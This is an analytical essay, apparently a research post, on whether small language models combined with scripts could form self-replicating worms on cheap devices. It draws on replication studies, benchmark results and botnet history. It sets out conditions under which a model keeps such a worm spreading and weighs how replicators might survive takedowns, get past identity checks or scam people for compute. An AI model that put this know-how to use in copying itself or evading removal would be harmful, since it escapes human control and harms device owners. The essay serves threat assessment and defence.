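A more serious difficulty is that publishing a powerful harness may help attackers. Kinniment and colleagues did not release their agents' code, whereas Pan and colleagues released theirs, arguing that outsiders can't check or reproduce results without it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scores and a general description, and share the code privately with other testers. Outsiders would then have to trust those testers, but they would know how much of the work people had scripted.

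A model's results can also go out of date after its release. If someone writes a better harness two years later, a model that was safely below the threshold may exceed it without any change to its weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can then restrict access, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so applying the threshold only before release would not be enough.

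## What happens when the environment changes

A better harness can make an old model more dangerous without any change to its weights. A released worm, however, can become less effective over time because its code stays the same while people repair, replace and defend the machines around it. A script that worked in January may fail in June.

The hybrid design keeps a model in reserve for such failures. But as with the bill-paying script, the code has to detect a failure before the model can diagnose and repair it.

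### Four kinds of change

The table covers changes to the machines that a worm tries to enter or run on. New payment terms or hosting rules can also break a script.

| Change | Effect on fixed code | Can the software notice? | Can a model diagnose it? | Can a model repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched weakness | Fails unless another method on its list works | Usually, because it does not get in | Often | Only if the machine has another weakness |
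| Unfamiliar hardware | The prepared program does not run | Usually, from an error | Often, from the error message | Often |
| Missing software component | Installation stops | Usually, from an error | Usually, since the error often names the component | Usually, if the machine has room for it |
| Defender's response | Stops, or carries on to no purpose | Often not | Sometimes | Often not, because the obstacle lies outside the machine |

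If a patch blocks one method, the script can try the next on its list. When it has tried them all, a model could look for a weakness that the script's author never considered. The Toronto worm often found a weakness, but its makers had planted at least one on every machine, and a well-patched machine may have none.

Many of the cheap devices that Anthropic worries about get patches slowly. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, told Scripps News that phones and computers have dedicated engineers who write patches, whereas many cheap devices never get one. He said the way to patch a home router is to "throw it away and buy a new one". He overstates this, since Deutsche Telekom soon repaired the flaw behind the router attack of 2016. But if a device never gets a patch, the script that exploits its flaw keeps working, so a model adds little to getting into it.

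Unfamiliar hardware and missing components cause trouble once the worm is inside a computer. Both usually produce an error message, which lets the script detect the failure and gives the model information about it. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's study, lists wrong software versions, mismatched drivers and conflicting packages as faults that can occupy a human programmer for hours. These faults are tedious, but nobody designed them to mislead. The model can install a missing package, but it can't fix a hardware limit such as too little memory on a television box.

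Defenders can control what information reaches the worm. One method Anthropic recommends is quarantine, which internet providers used against Mirai. According to TechRadar, a quarantined customer can reach only a short list of approved sites. If the customer tries to visit any other site, the provider redirects the browser to instructions for removing the infection.

Suppose a script on a quarantined device requests a file and receives the page of instructions instead. If the script checks only that something has arrived, it continues with the wrong contents and never calls the model. If it checks the contents, it may call the model, which could correctly identify from the page that the provider has restricted the connection. But the model can't remove the restriction, because it is in the provider's equipment.

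Quarantine cleared 92% of Mirai infections within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customer, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The 74% is high partly because Mirai lived only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. A provider can quarantine customers without knowing which weakness a worm exploited, provided that it can tell which customers have the infection. A worm that carries a model would make those customers easier to identify, TechRadar notes, because it would send files of several gigabytes to newly infected devices and cause traffic between machines that don't normally communicate.

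### Brittle programs and identical copies

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described this kind of failure in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge, usually as rules. McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations.

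One of his examples was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before that. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria and drugs but not the possibility that a patient might die during the treatment. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, so the program was useful only with a person to supply the common sense.

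A worm's script is brittle in both of McCarthy's senses, since it works only within a limited range of situations and can't recognise its own limitations. A small language model can extend that range because its training covered much ordinary knowledge about how computers behave and what error messages mean. It helps less with recognising limitations, because small models are often bad at recognising what they don't know.

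Brittleness is worse for a worm than for MYCIN because every copy of the worm runs the same script. If 100 copies of a program each have a 10% chance of failing in a given week, and they fail independently, about ten fail that week and the other 90 can replace them. If all 100 instead depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of becoming false that week, there is a 90% chance that none fail and a 10% chance that they all do. The average loss is ten copies in both cases, but only the shared failure is likely to destroy the whole population at once.

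How sudden the loss is depends on what changes. Owners patch their machines at different times, so a patch gradually reduces the number of machines a worm can infect. A change to something all the copies use affects them together. For example, Tom's Hardware mentions that infected machines could download a model's weights from an outside repository instead of from one another. If the repository removed the files, every copy that relied on it would lose its source of weights on the same day.

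Adding a model makes the copies behave less alike, because its output varies between attempts. Two copies that meet the same obstacle may try different remedies, and one of them may work. But the copies still share weights, and therefore many blind spots. If the model never recognises a certain kind of fault, every copy will probably miss it, however many there are.

Worms can be polymorphic, meaning they change their appearance and behaviour. Bailey, a co-author of the Mirai study, told Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same. Retraining seems unnecessary for changing behaviour, since Anthropic's copies improved by passing on notes. He has a point about the weights, though, which did not change.

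### Anthropic's tests on unfamiliar hardware

Zhou and Freeman's study, which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, provides the most direct evidence of how small models cope with unfamiliar machines. It tested several parts of replication separately, but none of its experiments combined them in a small model that spread on its own.

Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, the nine types included small developer boards, Apple computers, Xeon servers, a PC with a gaming graphics card, and specialised processors from Google and AMD. 华尔街见闻 reports that Qwen read the error logs and wrote scripts to install what was missing. A hybrid would need its model to do similar work.

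The result is a little less impressive than it sounds. Qwen was installing a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was released in 2024. Many people have since published instructions for running that model, and Qwen's training data probably included plenty of them. Success on eight of nine types also doesn't mean that eight of nine attempts succeeded. In a related test, the same model's first generation succeeded only 45% of the time.

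In that test, the researchers examined whether copies could learn from their predecessors. When one copy of Qwen failed or got stuck, the researchers' software started a new copy and gave it the earlier one's error logs, notes and record of what it had tried. They ran six generations this way.

Several news reports say that the success rate rose from 45% to 84%. Both 华尔街见闻 and Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026) give 45% for the first generation and between 61% and 84% for the later ones, so 84% is the best result of any generation, not a level that the copies sustained. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* places the 84% result in the fifth generation. If that is right, the sixth did no better.

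Even 61% is a real improvement on 45%. Trying again would also help, since two independent attempts at 45% have a 70% chance of at least one success. But an attempt on a cheap television box could take days, so a copy that is more likely to succeed the first time has a large advantage. The news reports don't give the success rate for fresh copies without notes, which is needed to show how much the notes contributed.

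Zhou and Freeman also let the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, but the small model's results did not improve. According to Infobae, the small model couldn't formulate useful questions, and the researchers left the matter open.

One possible explanation is that the next copy receives notes whether or not it asks for them, but an adviser can only answer the question it receives. Asking a good question requires partly diagnosing the problem. A mechanic on the phone is much less useful to a driver whose car won't start if the driver doesn't think to mention the clicking noise. If this explanation is right, the small model's main weakness was in diagnosing the fault rather than knowing the remedy, and access to a cleverer model would not rescue a hybrid whose own model can't describe its problem.

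### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman tested whether cheap devices could run a model at all. They bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each, connected them on a local network, and divided Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, among them. Each box held two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Because the researchers divided the model themselves, the experiment shows what the hardware can do but not whether a model could have arranged the division.

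The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a short sentence would take about half a minute. Anthropic estimated that setting up a new host would take 71 to 150 hours, which at that speed is roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens spent reading errors, writing commands and trying again.

Home devices are also unreliable hosts, since people unplug them. If each box were switched on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be on together only 46% of the time. Whenever one was off, the model would stop unless another device held the same layers. Unplugging one box may make no difference to a network of millions, as 华尔街见闻 claims, but it could stop the group of 15 that shares one copy of the model.

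Tom's Hardware considers the scheme inefficient. Two million boxes, about as many devices as the Kimwolf botnet hijacked, could run some 133,000 copies of Gemma. By Anthropic's estimate, their combined output would equal that of about 40 Nvidia H100s, a type of data-centre processor. A month before the study, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested that AI might soon be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a botnet, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Such a botnet would need far more computing power than 40 processors provide if it had to run its own AI model.

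Tom's Hardware also calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 "agent-years", even at 28 hours each, Anthropic's fastest estimate for Qwen. That figure is correct, but it makes the spread sound slower than it could be because it adds up the work of copies that can run at the same time. If every copy produced another every 28 hours and none failed, one infection would grow to two million in 21 doublings, or about 25 days. At 51 hours, the slowest estimate for Qwen, it would take about 45 days. These are minimum times, since real copies would fail often and people would remove some of them. Whether the number of copies grows at all matters much more than how fast it doubles.

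### A network whose machines were all alike

The network experiment came closest to full replication. Zhou and Freeman created eight nodes in Google's cloud, each imitating an Android 15 device, and placed an agent on one. To succeed, the agent had to find the other nodes, get into them, transfer files, start an inference server on each, and continue from there.

The 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was the only open-weight model to complete the sequence unaided. It reached all eight nodes in four of five trials and seven in the other. Reuters says stronger models could also do it, in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, published in The Straits Times.

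The researchers simplified the problem. Every node had an administration port open with no password, and nobody defended the network. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the nodes, so it ran on a separate server. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Anthropic itself describes the result as an upper bound on success in the real world.

The nodes also all ran the same version of Android. Once an agent had worked out how to set up one of them, it could in principle repeat the same steps on the other seven, and a programmer who had seen the first node could have scripted those steps. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could complete a long sequence without losing track, but it revealed little about what happens when the environment changes. The hardware test had variety, but it left out finding the machines, getting into them and moving on.

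Researchers could test both by using a mixed network and changing it partway through. For instance, they could patch the open port after the fourth node and see whether each model detected that its method no longer worked or kept repeating it.

### The projection for the end of 2026

Anthropic expects models of the 30-billion-parameter class to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. It adds that small replicators "may be possible soon after", as quoted by Digital Trends. Zhou and Freeman made the projection using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They estimated when small models would reach GLM-5.2's score based on how quickly their scores had been rising.

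A general ability score may not predict how well a model does a particular task. The estimated date would be too early if small models matched GLM-5.2 on the index but still lost track during a long installation. It might also be too late, because GLM-5.2 passed the network test comfortably and a somewhat weaker model might have passed too. Infobae reports that the researchers call the index a rough indicator, and its writer treats the date as a rough estimate. He also points out that Anthropic sells closed models and therefore benefits from the idea that open weights are dangerous, although he doesn't think this invalidates the experiment.

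Reactions in the weeks after the study offered opinions about the date but no new measurements. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have guessed summer 2027 but that Anthropic might well know more than he did. The two dates are only about half a year apart, so this is hardly a disagreement.

The best independent check is a set of tests by Palisade Research in May 2026, in which Qwen3.6-27B, a model within the size limit, broke into machines and copied itself. By that standard, small models had passed the threshold five months before Anthropic predicted that they soon would. But Palisade's model did not have to find its targets or fit onto cheap hardware. The date they passed it therefore depends heavily on how much of the work a test includes and what hardware it provides.

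Hardware is the larger obstacle to the scenario that made the headlines. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model would take up about 15 gigabytes, but the television boxes had 4 gigabytes of memory each. A small model may well pass Anthropic's network test by the end of 2026 or soon afterwards. To survive on real television boxes, it would also have to fit on one or be split across many, and work fast enough to replace the copies that people remove.

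### When each copy leaves fewer than one successor

A worm keeps spreading only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average before it disappears. Epidemiologists use the same rule for diseases. If the average is below one, every generation is smaller than the last and the worm dies out.

In a simple model with invented figures, each copy reaches four machines during its life. The script fits 70% of them and succeeds on half of those. Each copy then leaves 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4 successors, so 100 copies become 140 in the next generation and about 2,900 after ten generations.

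Suppose patches and new devices reduce the share of machines that fit the script to 20%. Each copy then leaves an average of 4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 successors. The 100 copies leave 40 successors, those leave 16, and the worm dies out after infecting about 67 more machines. The script still succeeds on half of the machines it fits, but it fits too few for the worm to keep spreading.

A model can restore growth by succeeding on some of the other 80%. If its success rate there is *m*, each copy leaves 4 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × *m*) successors. This equals one when *m* is 18.75%, so the worm grows if the model's success rate is any higher. Even a model that fails four times out of five, which would be nearly useless for most purposes, could keep the worm spreading.

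That calculation assumes that the model takes no time. If the model slows each copy so that it reaches two machines instead of four, the model must succeed on 50% of the machines that don't fit the script. The next table gives the success rate a model needs in other cases, again assuming that the script succeeds on half of the machines it fits.

| Machines each copy reaches | Script fits 40% | Script fits 20% | Script fits none |
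|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 19% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 29% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | Impossible | Impossible | 100% |

The success rate the model needs rises quickly as each copy reaches fewer machines. If each copy reaches only one, even a perfect model can at best keep the number of copies steady, and only if it handles every machine itself. Defenders can therefore stop a worm by removing copies sooner, without defeating its model.

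Anthropic's estimates suggest that a copy that lasted 14 days and set up one new host at a time could make about 7 to 12 attempts at Qwen's estimated speed on the television boxes, but only 2 to 5 at Gemma's. These figures leave out the time needed to find and enter each machine. With quarantine, 92% of Mirai's infections were gone by the fourteenth day, so most copies would have had much less time.

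A slow model can reduce the number of successors each copy produces. In the original setting, where the script fits 70% of machines, the script alone produces 1.4 successors per copy. Adding a model that halves the number of machines reached produces at most 2 × (0.35 + 0.3) = 1.3, even if the model never fails. So a model that helps a worm survive a hostile change may also slow its growth while conditions are good.

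A worm can also die out by chance, even when each copy leaves more than one successor on average. A copy that reaches four machines, with a 35% chance of success on each, leaves 1.4 successors on average but sometimes leaves none. If the chances are independent, a worm that starts from a single copy dies out about 37% of the time. Starting from many copies makes this unlikely, but it doesn't protect against a change that breaks every copy's script at once.

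### Failures that the script does not detect

So far, the example has assumed that the script passes every machine it can't handle to the model. Suppose instead that the script detects trouble on only a quarter of those machines and treats the rest as routine. With four machines reached and 20% fitting the script, the model must now succeed on 75% of the cases it receives to keep the numbers level, because 75% of a quarter is the same 18.75%. If the script detects trouble on fewer than 18.75% of the machines that don't fit, even a model that always succeeds can't keep the numbers level.

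A weak model is therefore most likely to be enough when faults are easy to notice, as with a missing component, which usually produces an error message. The machines also need to stay the same while the model tries again, failures need to have only minor consequences, and copies need to last much longer than the model's attempts take. Setting up inference on unfamiliar hardware meets most of these conditions, which may be why a 9-billion-parameter model did so well at it.

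Having the model check every step, not just those where the script calls it, would catch some of the silent failures. But on a processor as slow as a television box's, the checks would reduce the number of machines each copy reaches, and a small model might not recognise the fault. Qwen couldn't form a useful question even after detecting that it was stuck, and it would presumably have more trouble detecting a failed step that appeared to have worked.

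Defenders can create silent failures on purpose. Security researchers have long run honeypots, decoy machines that let malware in so it can be studied. Suppose half of the machines in the original example are honeypots that look just like the rest. The script succeeds on them at the usual rate, and each copy records an average of 1.4 successors. Only 0.7 of those are on real machines, and the copies on honeypots spread no further. The worm is dying out, but every step appears to have succeeded, so the script doesn't call the model.

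## Whether money, hosting and survival can be left to a script

A worm that earns money, rents servers or tries to survive removal has to deal with people who can adapt, as honeypot operators can. A routine that installs software on one television box will work on every identical box until somebody alters them. But a hosting company can raise its prices, ask for another document or close an account at any time, and it may do so because it has noticed the worm's scripted behavior.

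Suppose the electricity supplier in the earlier example announces that it will take no more payments until the account holder confirms their identity. The script has no instruction for this, so it halts and calls the small model. The model correctly identifies what the supplier requires, but it can't provide the confirmation because it isn't the account holder, and a more capable model would have the same problem.

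### Receiving money and spending it

Criminal software has long been able to collect money automatically. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected Windows computers. In April 2009 it began to install scareware, a program that frightened people into buying fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Nearly a million people bought it, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). The program could show everyone the same offer, and the victims made the payments themselves.

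The worm did not run the business, though. Asghari and colleagues think the scareware was probably there under a contract that paid per installation, which people must have negotiated.

Spending money is harder to script because the seller has to accept the customer. Banks and payment companies verify a customer's identity through know-your-customer checks before providing a service. They may also repeat the check later, refuse a payment or ask what an account is for. Fixed code can pay the same invoice for years, but it can't answer a question its author never expected. A model could draft an answer, but the check is meant to establish that a real person or company is behind the account. If the software's author opens the account before release, the account is tied to the author, and the company can close it when the author is arrested.

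Software on hijacked devices avoids most of this because its victims bear the costs. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers on forms a replicator might take, including a slow "digital slime mold" living on poorly secured devices and a model that "scams people for compute credits". The first needs no money, but it can run only on its victims' devices, which may be as slow as Anthropic's television boxes.

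The table shows whose decision each task depends on and how far fixed code can get with it.

| Task | Whose decision it depends on | What fixed code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a payment | The payer and the payment company | Repeat the same request for as long as the account stays open |
| Open an account | A company that checks identity | Little, because the company wants a real customer and its questions vary |
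| Renew a server rental | The hosting company | Pay each bill until the terms change or a payment fails |
| Stay on a neglected device | The owner, who may not know about the infection | Often keep running for years |
| Recover from organised removal | Police, companies and security researchers | Only what the author prepared in advance |

### RepliBench, part by part

Language models have improved quickly at simplified versions of these tasks. On 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two leading models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. The tasks include passing know-your-customer checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

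The five best models the institute tested in the third quarter of 2025 did best on the parts of the suite that cover obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and to keep access to them. The suite also covers obtaining model weights, which a hybrid doesn't need to steal.

This ranking is almost the reverse of what the history of worms would suggest. Fixed code has been copying itself onto other people's computers since 1988, but the models had difficulty with this. They did better at the tasks that fixed code handles worst, which are those that depend on companies. On these results, it seems sensible for a hybrid to use a script to copy the software and a model to deal with companies such as banks.

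The results are weaker support for a hybrid than they seem. Morris's worm never had to install several gigabytes of model weights, so its record is little evidence of whether a script could do that on an unfamiliar machine. The money tasks are also simplified, and the institute warns that success on them does not guarantee success on real ones. A real payment company can tighten its checks after seeing the first few suspicious customers, which a fixed test can't do.

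A replicator would also have to complete the parts in sequence without anyone noticing. The 60% is an average over separate tasks, and a model that completed each of four independent stages 60% of the time would complete all four 13% of the time. The institute concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. That judgement covers models released up to October 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better.

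The scores are harder to interpret for small models. The institute cites estimates that the best open-source models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, so some open models may have matched the summer 2025 scores by early 2026. But many of the best open models, such as GLM-5.2, are far too large for a household device. The breakdown by part covers only the five top scorers, and a much smaller model may not have the same strengths.

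### Worms that outlasted their operators

The Conficker worm exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, but a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Every day, each infected machine checked a new list of 250 web addresses for instructions. From late January, a group that included Microsoft and the organisations that register web addresses blocked or took over those addresses. This largely cut the operators off from the infected machines, and they eventually abandoned the worm.

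Six years later, nearly a million machines still had it. Asghari and colleagues calculated that, at the median clean-up rate across the 62 countries they studied, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, half of the infections last more than 18 months, and removing 99% of them takes about ten years. Germany, Japan and several other countries had national programmes to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found that these had no visible effect. The infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

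Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers didn't consider a neutralised botnet enough of a threat to act on. If so, being abandoned helped Conficker last.

PlugX is a spying program more than 15 years old. One version, from 2020, also copies itself between computers on USB sticks. *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* (Szappanos) describes outbreaks of a variant that drew attention in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and later appeared in Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. Its copies reported to a single internet address. By September 2023 anyone could acquire that address, and the security company Sekoia took it over for $7, as its researchers Aimé and Meslay (2024) recount in *Unplugging PlugX*.

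Between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted Sekoia's server every day, and more than 2.5 million did over six months. The daily figure is the better guide to the worm's size because a home computer's address can change from week to week, so the six-month total counts many computers several times.

Sekoia found that it could make an infected computer delete the worm by sending a single reply, but the USB stick would stay infected. It also wrote a program that cleaned both, but this worked only if the stick was plugged in at the time. On 18 July 2024, French authorities began using Sekoia's work to clean computers, and CyberInsider reported hundreds of early successes, a small number compared with the 90,000 addresses a day.

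PlugX could also be taken over after it was abandoned. Aimé and Meslay warn that someone else can take control of a supposedly dead botnet and use it again, since anyone could have bought PlugX's address for $7 before they did. A hybrid whose script relied on one fixed address would have the same weakness once its author stopped maintaining it.

Conficker and PlugX show that infections can last for years, but a worm can last that long without sustaining itself. The number of Conficker infections was shrinking very slowly, so each copy was leaving fewer than one successor on average.

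Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, is a better example of fixed code sustaining itself. It appeared in 2019. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its makers or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced the malware with a program that shut down its network activity. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still counted an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025, even though many people thought the update had ended the botnet. A 2022 study had found about 17,000.

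The median Mozi infection lasted about 10 hours and the mean was 49 hours, yet the number of infected devices stayed fairly steady for months. Mozi must therefore have been infecting devices about as fast as it lost them, although some of the new infections were probably reinfections. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new code or instructions, and the newest flaw that Mozi exploited dated from 2022. Each infected device stored the malware and passed it on, so nobody had to pay for a server.

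A change in its surroundings even helped Mozi. In September 2025, infections rose sharply in Pakistan, where the number of infected addresses at one internet provider went from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old devices had come onto the network. A script written for old flaws can spread again when somebody plugs in an old router that still has them.

The Mozi botnet has kept running without an operator, but it probably does nothing for its makers. Many infected devices still try to report to a web address that appears to be offline, and there is no sign that the botnet earns money.

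### What the operators were still needed for

Conficker's operators changed it repeatedly while they ran it. An update on 29 December 2008 gave it more ways to spread. When defenders began blocking its web addresses, the operators used two small mistakes in March 2009 to send part of the botnet a new version, which generated 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250. The April version then brought in the scareware. The fixed code kept Conficker alive for years afterwards, but it took people to get past the block and make money from the worm.

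Asghari and colleagues report that the scareware business led police to put more effort into finding those responsible for Conficker than they had when it only spread. In 2011 the FBI and police in other countries arrested several people over a $72 million scareware fraud.

Kimwolf, the botnet of television boxes, has depended on its operators in much the same way. Digital Watch's *New Kimwolf Android botnet linked to a record-breaking DDoS attacks* put it at about 1.8 million devices and reported that it had repeatedly come back after defenders disrupted the servers that send it orders. In February 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version. Kimwolf's developers had responded to two takedowns the previous December by adding backup ways for infected devices to reach the operators. They had also moved the job of spreading from the main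 program to separate software.

Not every change worked. Benjamin Brundage, whose company Synthient tracks the botnet, said the operators were experimenting with anonymity networks as a backup (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Tens of thousands of devices tried to join one of these networks at once and disrupted it.

According to *I2P 2.11.0 Ships Post-Quantum Crypto After Botnet Siege*, Brundage also said that the operators had alienated some of their more competent developers and that the botnet had then lost more than 600,000 devices. He said those who remained "don't seem to know what they're doing". If he is right, a botnet under attack can shrink quickly when skilled people leave, even if its code and operators remain. But security researchers had also blocked more than 550 control servers belonging to Kimwolf and its sister botnet Aisuru that January, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss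 came from incompetence.

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against Kimwolf and three other botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that the four had infected more than three million devices and that their operators made money by selling other criminals access. The department thanked PayPal, Amazon Web Services, Google and other companies for their help. A replicator that paid for its own hosting would need suppliers like these, which also help the police.

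Selling access can expose a botnet even when the seller looks respectable. In July 2026, the FBI seized hundreds of web domains associated with NetNut, a service that sold the use of home internet connections and was run by a publicly traded company. Two weeks earlier, KrebsOnSecurity had reported that security firms connected NetNut to a botnet of at least two million devices.

Organised removal can be much faster than Conficker's slow decline suggests, as the quarantine of Mirai's victims showed. Much of the difference comes from the malware itself, since a restart removes Mirai, whereas Conficker disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus products. Still, after two weeks, less than a third as many Mirai infections remained with quarantine as without any warning, which is a large reduction for a worm that has to replace its losses.

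### Whether a small model could take the operators' place

Fixed code can last for years on machines that nobody looks after. But no program in these cases also earned money, paid for its own servers and recovered from organised removal without human help. A small model might help with parts of that work, such as reading a notice about new payment terms or replying to a customer's complaint. The RepliBench results give some reason to expect that models will become good at such tasks.

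After a takedown, Kimwolf's developers could see that their control servers were gone, consider the botnet as a whole and write a new version on computers the defenders did not control. A small model on one television box can detect only that a connection has failed. It may not be able to tell whether the police have seized a server or somebody has unplugged the router, which call for different responses.

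The model's slowness is also a problem. Anthropic estimated that Qwen, running on a television box, would take 28 to 51 hours for each attempt to set up a new host. A copy that lasted as long as the average Mozi infection could make at most 1.7 attempts, some of which might fail. More than half of Mozi's infections would end long before the first attempt finished. Television boxes may stay infected longer than Mozi's devices do, and a few Mozi infections lasted throughout the study. Still, fixed code such as Mozi's can survive on devices that remove it within a day, but a worm that waits for a slow model probably can't.

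A hybrid without an operator, however, would not need everything that the people behind Kimwolf provided. They spent much of their effort keeping control of the botnet, and the authorities fought it mainly by taking that control away. Seizing control servers does little to software that doesn't receive commands. If the hybrid ran on hijacked devices and collected no money, there would also be no one collecting money for the police to arrest. It would only have to keep replacing the copies it lost, which Mozi has done without a model.

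So a small model is most likely to help where fixed code already does fairly well, by getting the worm onto a few more kinds of neglected device. It seems much less likely to give the worm a reliable income or help it outlast defenders trying to remove it. Michael Bailey, the Mirai researcher, told Engadget that "even misbehaving agents are going to have a hard time" against well-protected devices. Britain now bans easily guessed default passwords on new connected devices, which should gradually shrink the supply of easy targets but won't do much about older devices.

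Nobody has yet tested this directly. The evidence about money comes mostly from large models doing simplified tasks, and the evidence about survival comes from worms that had no model. A useful experiment would run a scripted replicator in a closed network for several simulated months, with a mock hosting company that changes its terms and defenders who respond to the replicator. It could compare the script alone, the script with a small model, and the script with a person who sends updates. RepliBench scores for small models, reported separately for each part of the benchmark, would also help.
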